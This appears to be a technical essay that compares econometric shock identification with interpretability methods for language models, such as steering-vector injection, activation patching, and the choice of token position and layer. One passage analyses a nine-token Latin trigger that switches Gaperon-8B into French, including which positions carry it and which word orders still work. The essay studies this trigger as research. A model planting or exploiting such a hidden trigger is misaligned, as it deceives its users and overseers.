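Economists can't choose the distribution of the shocks they study. For Ramey's defence news, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller calculate that 87% of the weight falls on positive shocks, partly because of a very large one at the start of the Korean War in 1950. The estimates therefore mainly reflect the effects of military build-ups rather than cuts.

A proxy, or external instrument, also gives a weighted average of causal effects, up to scale, if the average value of the proxy rises with the true shock. The relationship doesn't have to be linear, so a record that marks only whether a large positive or negative shock occurred is enough. A recursive ordering further requires that the residual from a linear regression of the variable on the controls can't be predicted from those controls, even by a nonlinear formula. The analysis doesn't cover sign restrictions.

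The remedies based on changing variance or non-normal shocks do much worse. With changing variance, some weights can be negative, so the estimate may have the wrong sign, and it can be nonzero when there is no effect at all. With non-normal shocks even a slight nonlinearity can mislead. In one example, the observed variables are

$$Y_1 = X + U \qquad\qquad Y_2 = \gamma(X - U)$$

where $X$ and $U$ are independent standard normal shocks and $\gamma$ is any nonlinear function, however close to a straight line. $X$ causes half of the variation in $Y_1$. But $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ happen to be independent of each other, so the method takes them for the shocks themselves and attributes all of the variation in $Y_1$ to one shock. No test on the data could reveal the mistake.

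Virolainen (2026), in *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis*, responds to this result with a method for fully nonlinear systems. It needs an observed outside variable that changes the distributions of the shocks, and it assumes a particular mathematical form for those distributions. Under these assumptions, the method recovers the shocks except for their order and signs, and the economist then names each one by its estimated effects. Virolainen applies the method to oil prices and American industrial production, using an index of economic uncertainty as the outside variable. The outside variable must not alter how the system responds to a given shock and history. For a language model, the type of text may not meet this condition, because the model may well respond differently to the same concept in a poem and in a legal contract.

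### The injected vector is itself an impact vector

An injection at a random position and strength is an observed shock, the best case in the analysis of Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller. The experimenter needs none of these remedies to find out when the shock arrives or how large it is. What random choice can't settle is the content of the shock. Suppose that later layers read the concept from an activation as $w_x^\top h$ and the correlate as $w_y^\top h$. Injecting $a v$ changes these by

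$$\Delta x = a\, w_x^\top v \qquad\qquad \Delta y = a\, w_y^\top v$$

The pair $(w_x^\top v,\; w_y^\top v)$ is the impact vector of the injection. By choosing $v$, the researcher sets the column of $H$ that economists work hard to identify. Randomizing $a$ makes the comparison between runs with and without the vector fair, but it does not change how much of $y$ the vector contains.

The most common recipe for $v$ takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. In the example, suppose that $x$ can't in fact move $y$ at once, so a pure $x$ shock has the impact vector (1, 0). Over a long series, $x$ has variance 2.78 and its covariance with $y$ is 1.94. Texts that differ by 1 in $x$ therefore differ on average by 1.94/2.78, or 0.7, in $y$. A difference of means turns this correlation into an impact vector of (1, 0.7). If the researcher first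 removes whatever the past predicts and compares only the innovations, the result is (1, 0.5). The responses of $y$ are:

| How the researcher built the vector | Same step | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, full activations | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.565 |
| Difference of means, innovations only | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.515 |
| $x$ alone | 0 | 0.3 | 0.39 |

The middle row is the same as the row for "$x$ may move $y$ at once" in the earlier table. A researcher who takes a difference of means over innovations in effect assumes this ordering, perhaps without noticing.

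The top two rows correctly show what follows when the concept appears with the features that usually accompany it, which is reasonable to measure if the aim is to predict how the model reacts to ordinary French text. They don't show what French does without the formality. Control vectors of the kind Raj used, with the same length and a random direction, can't separate the effects of French and formality either. They rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the effect, but a random vector carries hardly any formality, so formality remains a possible cause.

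Removing $y$ from the vector is not always right. If the model computes $y$ from $x$ after the injection layer, injecting $x$ alone still lets the later layers add $y$, and the response includes it. If the model has already computed $y$ from $x$ before the injection layer, then $y$ at that site is one of the effects of $x$, and removing it leaves only the part of the effect of $x$ that doesn't depend on $y$. A researcher therefore has to decide whether formality only accompanies French in the sample or whether French causes it inside the model.

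### Ways of cleaning the direction

Matched pairs are the most direct way to get a clean vector, because they prevent contamination. Averaging the difference over many pairs removes a correlate that varies from pair to pair, but not one that changes with the concept in every pair. The recipe of Rubin and colleagues uses the fixed sentence "Here is a word: c" to hold the surrounding text constant, but it can't control for the word's own spelling, frequency or part of speech.

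A second option is to build a direction $d_y$ for the known correlate and project it out:

$$v' = v - \frac{v^\top d_y}{d_y^\top d_y}\, d_y$$

This works if $d_y$ contains only $y$. But building $d_y$ by the same method as $v$ mixes some $x$ into it. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular axes, and the innovation-based vectors are $v = (1, 0.5)$ and $d_y = (0.5, 1)$. The formula subtracts $0.8\,d_y$ from $v$, which leaves $(0.6, -0.3)$. Per unit of $x$, the original vector raised $y$ by 0.5 and the cleaned vector lowers it by 0.5, so the error is the same size with the opposite sign.

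Unlike an economist, the experimenter can do better by measuring how far each vector moves $y$ immediately after the injection. Here $v$ moves $y$ by 0.5 and $d_y$ moves it by 1, so subtracting half of $d_y$ gives (0.75, 0), which contains no $y$. The method requires a good measure of $y$ and effects that add up roughly linearly at the strengths used. It also doesn't remove correlates that the researcher hasn't thought of.

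A concept may not be cleanly separable from what moves with it. *Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to match a variable in a simple causal model to part of a network's activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the usual score for such matches assumes that different variables occupy disjoint activations, which may not be true. If the model stores French and formality in overlapping patterns, removing one also removes part of the other.

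A third option follows the economists' definition of an innovation and keeps only the part of the activation that earlier tokens don't predict. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis that makes a split of this kind:

$$h_t = h_t^{\text{predictable}} + h_t^{\text{novel}}$$

An attention module predicts what it can of each activation from the activations at earlier positions, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the rest. The study trained the method on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and repeated much of the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B.

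To motivate the split, Lubana and colleagues measured how much of an activation's variance its context can explain, and found that up to 500 earlier tokens explain as much as 80%. Their calculation uses the current activation to find the combination of earlier activations closest to it, whereas a VAR must make its prediction before seeing the new value. Some of the 80% would also arise by chance, since 500 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would capture about 22% of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction.

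The trained method has a similar limitation. Its attention module selects earlier activations based on the current one, so its novel part is not an innovation in the economists' sense. The apparent size of the predictable part also depends on the measure, because a large, slowly changing component adds a lot of length but little variance. Across stories, web text and code, the predictable part supplied 74% to 81% of the length of the reconstructed activation, but by itself explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. The novel part explained 64% to 66%.

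Whether to inject the novel part depends on the concept. The predictable part reflected the events of a story and, in chat transcripts, whether the user or the assistant was speaking. The novel part contained features that respond to particular words, such as features for slang and optimism. A researcher who keeps only the novel part might therefore capture a topic as it enters the text but discard the representation that maintains it afterwards.

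Interventions have provided little evidence so far. In one test, the model read a random walk over a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and the experimenters replaced the last word's representation with that of another node. Using the predictable part moved the next-word predictions to the new node's neighbours for 4 of 9 nodes. Using the novel part or the ordinary autoencoders gave no such control. Lubana and colleagues leave a systematic set of interventions to future work.

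Even a perfect forecast would remove only part of the contamination. In the table above, removing the predictable part reduces the contamination from 0.7 to 0.5, because it takes out the correlation that built up over earlier steps. The remaining 0.5 is correlation that arises within a single step, which no VAR can explain without a further assumption.

### When a direction works but the model doesn't use it

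A researcher could also skip the averages and search for a direction by its effect. DAS can do this by adjusting a direction until replacing the activation's coordinate along it changes the output in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction with exactly the right effect may still have nothing to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

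Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second hidden values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 produces, although the patch leaves the third value unchanged. The disconnected first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant second value.

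The same thing can happen in GPT-2 Small. On the name task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in the hidden units of the feed-forward part of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier research had found that this feed-forward part contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space have no effect on the output. They measured what share of the logit difference between the right and the wrong name each patch removes. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

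| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feed-forward part | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found there | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all the hidden units slightly helped the model, but replacing a single direction among them removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, even though that part has no effect of its own. This is what we would expect from the toy network. The direction in the residual stream passed a similar test, keeping 127.5%, and Makelov and colleagues argue that residual-stream directions are less prone to the problem.

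Makelov et al. (2023) call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They consider such directions to be simply facts about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the toy network, both sides accept the direction of the third value as sound. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

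That number depends on the length of the leftover vector. When the vector is rescaled to length one, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would widen the gap. The leftover of the suspect direction also gives 5 once rescaled, because a network with a single output has only one direction that is not disconnected. So we can't tell from the toy network whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

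In the rest of their reply, which concerns the experiments, Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find anything, and note that their own work with DAS on another model reached about 85%. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a job, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply force one particular answer. A researcher who learns a direction should fit it on many examples and test it on others.

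The two sides nearly agree on the practical question. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream changed 70% of the predictions, while the one in the feed-forward part changed 4%. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of the illusion paper published in 2024.

The dispute arises for the same reason as the economists' problem, in which rotated shocks fit the same data. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden values puts the suspect direction in the place of the sound one. Both descriptions fit everything the network does. The choice between them matters in GPT-2 because the feed-forward part and the residual stream are separate components, and a rotation that mixed them would no longer describe the network as its designers built it.

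Injection avoids half of this problem. A patch uses the chosen direction both to read the difference between two runs and to write it into one of them, and the illusion requires both steps. An injection only writes, so a disconnected part of the vector wastes some of its length but does no other harm. A dormant part can still drive the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researcher can remove the part of the vector that the next computation ignores and measure how much ordinary texts vary along the rest. If they hardly vary, the injection shows what the model could be made to do but gives little evidence of what the concept does in ordinary text.

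## Choosing the token position in a given text

Once researchers have a vector for the concept, or a pair of prompts that differ in it, they next choose the token position at which to intervene. This is easiest when the text already exists, because they can see every token in advance. During generation, they have to decide when to intervene before knowing what the model will write.

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". The first step is to mark where the concept becomes available, where the model uses it, and which tokens lie between. If each word is one token, the marks are:

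| The | Space | Needle | is | in | downtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | name incomplete | concept available | between | between | concept used to predict the next token |

Matched prompts let the researcher mark some positions with certainty. If the second prompt names a different landmark, every activation before the first differing token is the same in both runs, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Patching there must have no effect, so any sizeable effect points to an error in the code. From the first differing token onward, the marks are guesses, which the researcher tests by patching each position in turn, usually at many layers.

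A full sweep of a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 1,600 patched runs. Attribution patching is a cheaper method that estimates all the effects from the gradient of the outcome $M$:

$$M_{\text{patched}} - M \approx (z^* - z)^\top \nabla_z M$$

Here $z$ is the activation at a site and $z^*$ is its value in the other run. The estimate treats the model as linear between the two values, so the researcher should confirm the highest-ranked sites by actually patching them.

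### The last token of the subject

The best-known sweep of this kind is the causal tracing of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input vectors of every token in the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one vector from the clean run at a time. This had a large effect in the top layers at the last token of the prompt, and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

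Meng and colleagues call the first result unsurprising and the second a discovery. The second fits the marks above because "Needle" is the first position that can draw on the whole name. At "Space", the name could still have been "Space Shuttle". They argue that feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and attention later copies the retrieved information to the end of the prompt.

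*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. Attention in such models normally runs in both directions, so every token of a name can draw on all the others. Left-to-right processing therefore can't be the whole reason the last subject token stands out.

How much the last subject token stands out also depends on the design of the experiment. Zhang and Nanda repeated the sweep on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. At each position, they patched the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, then added up the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject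 tokens.

| How the subject was corrupted | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped for another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps and the logit difference. With those settings the last subject token is only 22% ahead, and with noise instead of swaps the middle tokens matter more. The ranking of positions therefore depends on the measure, but these figures cover only the feed-forward outputs, so they can't be used directly to revise the 8.7 points, which come from restoring the whole vector.

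They prefer swaps because noise produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. When the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on that name. After a swap, these heads showed the same pattern with the two names exchanged, but after noise they put almost equal attention on each name (0.26 and 0.21).

Which tokens are corrupted also matters, because a patch can trace only what differs between the clean and corrupted runs. For example, the correct next word after "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" is "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

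### What the last position hides

Many patching experiments change activations only at the last position of the prompt. Every prompt has a last position, so prompts of different lengths don't need to be aligned. It is also the only position that can use information from the entire input, which is why Kulumba and colleagues call it the natural place for any computation that depends on the full text.

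The drawback of intervening at the last token position is that any information the model uses to predict the next token must end up there. After the top layer, the next-token scores depend only on the vector at that position, so restoring it brings back the clean prediction completely, whatever the concept is. A strong effect at the last position in the top layers therefore follows from the architecture and doesn't show where the concept entered the text.

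A nine-token Latin trigger switches Gaperon-8B into French. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the ninth token removed the French signal, while corrupting the first eight, singly or together, had almost no effect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal passes through a single position. However, their prompts end with the trigger, so the ninth token both completes it and is the position where the model makes its prediction. Adding a few English words after the trigger would separate the two. A sweep over positions could then show whether the signal stays at the ninth token or attention has already copied it to later ones.

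Their tests of word order help show where in the text the trigger becomes available. With the nine tokens in random order, only 12% of prompts favoured French, against 98% in the original order. Reordering the three Latin words while keeping each one intact usually had little effect. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. The model apparently needs all three words, in almost any order, so the trigger becomes available at the end of whichever word comes last.

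### Lining up different texts

To average over many prompts, the researcher has to decide which positions count as the same. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studied automatic methods for finding circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a behaviour. These methods usually add up each connection's scores over all positions, which causes two kinds of error. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of 5 and looks unimportant. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

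Both errors were common in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Allowing positive and negative scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, while ranking different samples of the data by the same method changed only 3.9%. The second error changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different samples.

When every prompt follows one template, researchers can average effects position by position. For other texts, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans with fixed roles, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The choice of span boundaries affects how well the resulting circuits work. In "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", a valid answer has to be greater than 41. A language model that divided such prompts without further guidance put all four digits of the first year in one span. Human researchers separated the 17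 from the 41, and so did the language model when it was also given the tokens that most influenced the prediction. The small circuits found with separate spans reproduced the original model's answers better than those found with a single span.

Taking positions into account gave much smaller circuits with about the same accuracy. On the task with years, the circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. But the method still adds up scores within a span, so opposite effects there can cancel out. It also requires the spans to come in the same order in every text, so a concept that sometimes comes before the question and sometimes after it needs two analyses.

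### Positions that should not matter

A large effect at the chosen position means little unless the same intervention has a small effect at a position where the concept should play no part. Such a position can be hard to find. *Copying Before Suppression* tested four positions in Pythia 160M, a small open model, on the name task. At each position, it replaced the activations in three neighbouring layers with random vectors of the same length. Without this intervention, the fully trained model favoured the right name by a logit difference of 3.79.

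| Position replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.08 |
| The token right after it, chosen as a control | −4.45 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | −4.13 |
| The name mentioned once, which is the answer | −9.06 |

The control had a slightly larger effect than the second mention. One likely reason is that a random vector can disrupt whatever later layers use from that position. Another is that the token after the first mention plays a role in this task. Haklay and colleagues list it among the five positions that earlier research on GPT-2 Small found to matter for the task.

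A fairer control would patch in activations that the model produces on ordinary text. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the researcher could replace the activations at "store" with the activations at "park" from an otherwise identical prompt. This changes real content at a similar distance from the end, but the content is irrelevant to the answer.

The study replaced the activations at the second mention with ordinary ones from a prompt that had a different name there. The logit difference fell by 4.12, almost exactly as much as with random vectors. The drop therefore came from losing the original information, and the new name made hardly any difference.

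### When information arrives before the event

Economists date a shock to when the information arrives, which can be well before the visible event. For example, governments often announce tax changes in advance, and households and firms start to react at once. Economists call such an announcement a news shock.

Suppose an announcement raises spending by 1, the effect shrinks by a fifth each quarter, and the tax change itself takes place two quarters later. An economist who dates the shock by the tax change would compare spending with its level in the quarter before:

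| Quarters since the announcement | 0 | 1 | 2 (tax change) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True response | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Change since the quarter before the tax change | | | −0.16 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

The tax change appears to reduce spending, when in fact spending is above its normal level throughout.

Leeper, Walker and Yang showed in 2013 that a VAR can go wrong for the same reason when its data do not record the news. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be news with variance 1, and suppose that a variable responds weakly at first and more strongly one quarter later:

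$$x_t = 0.5\,\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

This series has variance 1.25, and neighbouring quarters have a covariance of 0.5. The series $x_t = e_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$ has the same variance and covariances. A VAR always recovers the second version, because its innovations are the part of the data that past values don't predict. It therefore gives a response of 1 followed by 0.5, when the true response is 0.5 followed by 1. The usual remedy is to add a variable that records the news itself, such as Ramey's series on American defence spending.

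The word that expresses a concept may come after the token that led the model to expect it, and that earlier token may be the better place to intervene. Rhyme is the clearest example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They then suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

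A researcher who assumed that the concept became active only at the word "rabbit" would make the same two mistakes as the economist. They would find no effect from changing the planning features just before that word, and they would use the words "like a" as a baseline even though those words are already part of the concept's effect.

Other models do not necessarily work this way. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear classifiers to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of three families, the classifiers did markedly better there than at the first word of the new line, so the information was available. But patching the line break changed the rhyme in only one of these models, Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme (confidence interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching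 the line break had almost no effect, while patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at every layer.

The effective position can also change with depth. In Gemma-3-27B, it moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered rhymes in many models by injection. In most of the open models up to 30 billion parameters, the effective position remained the rhyme word.

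Models seem to anticipate tokens this far ahead only rarely. The rhymes were about eight tokens ahead on average, but on ordinary text, the classifiers in *Where's the Plan?* predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Researchers are therefore most likely to date a concept too late where an earlier part of the text constrains a later one, as in verse.

To check for anticipation, the researcher can cut the text off at an earlier token and sample many continuations from the model. If most continuations from the line break end in "rabbit", the word was already likely at that point.

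Some experiments study the timing of an intervention relative to a token. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes one in which the experimenter writes an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply. In the next turn, the model says the word was an accident. The experimenter then reruns the conversation, adding a vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, and the model accepts the word as intentional. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The conversation is the same in both runs until the model judges the word, so the difference must come from the activations.

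The result suggests that the model checks what it was representing before the word appeared. But the injection might instead make bread seem relevant to the whole conversation, so that any mention of it looks natural. Distinguishing these explanations requires injecting the same vector at the same strength after the word. If the model still rejects "bread" as unintended, the order matters, not just the concept's presence.

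### Why restoring one position may not restore the answer

Even perfectly restoring the right position may not bring back the clean answer. The decomposition in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* showed that such a patch leaves a context term, the part of the loss that remains because the other positions still hold the corrupted context. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch restores 3 of the 6 lost points and the context term is the other 3.

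The reverse experiment can attribute a different share of the effect to the same position. Suppose putting the corrupted vector into the clean run lowers the outcome only from 4 to 3. The position now accounts for 1 of the 6 points instead of 3. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because other positions carry some of the same information, so the clean context can partly make up for the corrupted vector. If the model instead needed several positions together, restoring one would raise the outcome only a little, while corrupting one would lower it a lot. A researcher can find out which case applies by running both experiments.

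The effect of patching one position can depend heavily on what the other positions contain. Kulumba and colleagues restored the clean vector at the last position in layer 3, with two kinds of corruption at the trigger tokens. The patch recovered 47% of the effect when common English words replaced the trigger, but only 1% when noise replaced it. Attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to combine the restored vector with information from the other trigger positions, and noise leaves no usable information there. From layer 7 onward, after this step, the results for the two kinds of corruption agreed to within about 3 percentage points.

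The context term also limits what a patch can reveal about a change to the whole prompt. In one experiment, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* compared two prompts that contained the same suggested answer, presented as a cue in one and as unrelated text in the other. Both were followed by identical written reasoning. It then patched the difference between the runs at the positions that predict the answer. Across 82 maths and health questions, the patch's effect correlated at only 0.62 with the effect of changing the prompt.

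Patching more positions can shrink the context term. If the patch restores every position at one layer, the term is zero for the next token, because the later layers compute that token only from the restored activations. The term does not stay zero as the model generates more text, because in the layers up to the patch, each new token still attends to keys and values computed from the corrupted prompt.

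Injecting a concept at a single position doesn't reproduce a text that contains the concept throughout. Adding a French vector at one word of an English story changes one activation and leaves the context English. The response therefore shows what the model does with one French-looking activation among English ones. In a story written in French, nearly every position would be different.

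## Choosing the layer and component

After choosing a position, the researcher repeats the intervention there at every layer and plots the effect against depth. At the last token of the prompt, recovery always reaches 100% by the top layer. At an earlier token, such as "Needle" in the Space Needle prompt, the effect on the answer must fall to zero by the top layer. The information moves to the end of the prompt in the layers where the curve for "Needle" falls and the curve for the last token rises.

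An injection sweep needs a separate vector for each layer, built from that layer's activations and scaled to their typical length. Once the sweep points to a few layers, the researcher can narrow the search to their attention heads and feed-forward parts.

### A known order, but a different shock at each layer

The architecture fixes the order of the layers within one position, so researchers don't have to assume a recursive ordering as economists do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the network's computation as its causal graph, in which the researcher knows every variable and equation.

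The choice of layer matters because a change made early passes through more computation and has more ways to reach later tokens. Suppose that at each layer, influence either stays at its position or moves to a later one. With one layer left above the injection, there is one route to the token three places later. With two layers left there are 4, and with 16 there are 816. Most of these routes probably carry very little influence, but together they let the model compute consequences of the concept that a late injection would skip.

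Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested whether injections at different layers amount to the same thing. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors at most layers raised accuracy. An early vector might simply turn into the later layers' vectors on its way up. To find out, they computed the shift that a vector $s_i$, injected at layer $i$, causes at a later layer $\ell$:

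$$\Delta_{\ell,i}(x) = h^{(\ell)}(x;\, s_i) - h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Sinii and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Qwen model, one layer after the injection, the shifts on different tokens had a similarity of at least 0.8 to their average. The similarity then declined but stayed above 0.3, so the shifts still partly shared a direction through the remaining layers. However, the shift was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at the later layer. Perpendicular vectors can sometimes produce the same behaviour, so they also trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, but neither matched the original's accuracy.

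Vectors injected at adjacent top layers can work through different mechanisms. In the Qwen model, the last layer's vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt without injecting the vector gave about 75% of the same accuracy improvement. The vector one layer earlier raised accuracy more and worked mostly through the feed-forward part of the final layer. A sweep over layers therefore compares different shocks, each with its own impact vector, even when they have the same effect on a benchmark.

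### Where a concept can be read and where changing it matters

A linear classifier can usually detect a concept at many layers, so its accuracy is of little help in choosing one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained classifiers for concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it. From three eighths of the way up the layers, the AUROC for any given model and concept varied by at most 0.04.

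The choice of layer matters much more for injection. In Raj's sweeps, the best layers were 35% to 52% of the way up in two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. The best layer also depends on the behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that sentiment was easiest to steer at layer 21 in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 15 in Mistral, while the best layers for refusal were 20, 10 and 8. A researcher can't safely copy a layer from work on another model or concept.

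The logit lens, which applies the model's final output map to an intermediate activation, can help choose a layer with less compute than a full sweep. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used it to score how readily each layer's activations give the right words for 24 two-way concepts in five models. The scores predicted which layers were best for steering, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. In a separate demonstration on two small models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the text, but steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect in either model.

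This fits the flat classifier scores. A trained classifier can detect any trace of a concept, but the logit lens shows only what is already in a form the output map can use. The logit lens may be less helpful for concepts that no particular words express, such as a writing style.

Some concepts have more than one useful layer for intervention because the model works them out in steps. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models five examples of a two-step task, such as finding the opposite of a word and then capitalizing it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". They then blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward. When the block began at a middle layer, the models often completed only one step and gave "slow", but when it began later, they gave "Slow". The models apparently picked up the two parts of the task at different layers.

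Yang and colleagues then averaged the last-position activations from the two-step prompts and patched them into single-step prompts that contained no examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at the best layer for each step gave 92% of the benefit of real examples for finding opposites, but only 24% for capitalizing. A sweep that scored only the final answer "Slow" would not separate the effects on the two steps.

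### Narrowing to heads and feed-forward parts

Within the chosen layers, the researcher can patch the attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Attention heads are the natural candidates if the concept has to move between tokens, and the feed-forward block is the natural candidate if the model retrieves the concept at a single token position, as it seems to do with facts about a subject.

For a concept spread over a long answer, no single token provides a good score. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* instead scores heads by their effect on entire responses. Take the prompts "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and let the model answer both. Then run the prose prompt again, give one head the activation it had on the verse prompt, and compute

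$$\text{score} = \log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, \text{patched}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}}, \text{patched})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a whole response. The same difference without the patch is identical for every head, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking.

The score is a fixed-text measure, but the study tested the selected heads in free generation. It steered three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters toward refusal, less sycophancy or verse. An answer counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The averages cover ten strengths and twelve choices of how many heads to steer:

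| How the study chose the heads | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of linear classifiers | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Effect of setting each head to zero | 0.26 |

Choosing heads by setting them to zero worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them with classifiers sometimes worked better than patching. When the study overwrote heads in Qwen with their average activation on verse prompts, the heads chosen with classifiers succeeded 45% of the time and those chosen by patching 20%. For sycophancy, a random 3% of the heads was enough for complete success on the original prompts, so the choice of heads hardly matters for a concept this easy to steer.

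### Influence and importance

Patching, injection and removal can rank sites differently because they measure different things. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, separate a site's influence on later sites from its importance for the answer:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta} \qquad\qquad P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

Influence $I_{ij}$ is how much the activation at site $j$ changes per unit of change at site $i$, measured by raising and lowering the activation at site $i$ by $\delta$. Importance $P_i$ is how much replacing the activation at site $i$ with the average activation reduces the correct answer's lead $m$.

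Influence is effectively an impulse response from one site to another, although the study doesn't use that term. Importance also depends on how far the site normally is from its average. Suppose we measure both by their effect on the answer, and the effects are linear. A site that moves the answer by 2 per unit but is normally only 0.1 units from its average has an importance of 0.2. A site with less influence, moving the answer by 0.5 per unit, has an importance of 2 if it is normally 4 units from its average. Influence is therefore more useful for finding out what a concept could do, and importance for finding out what the model relies on.

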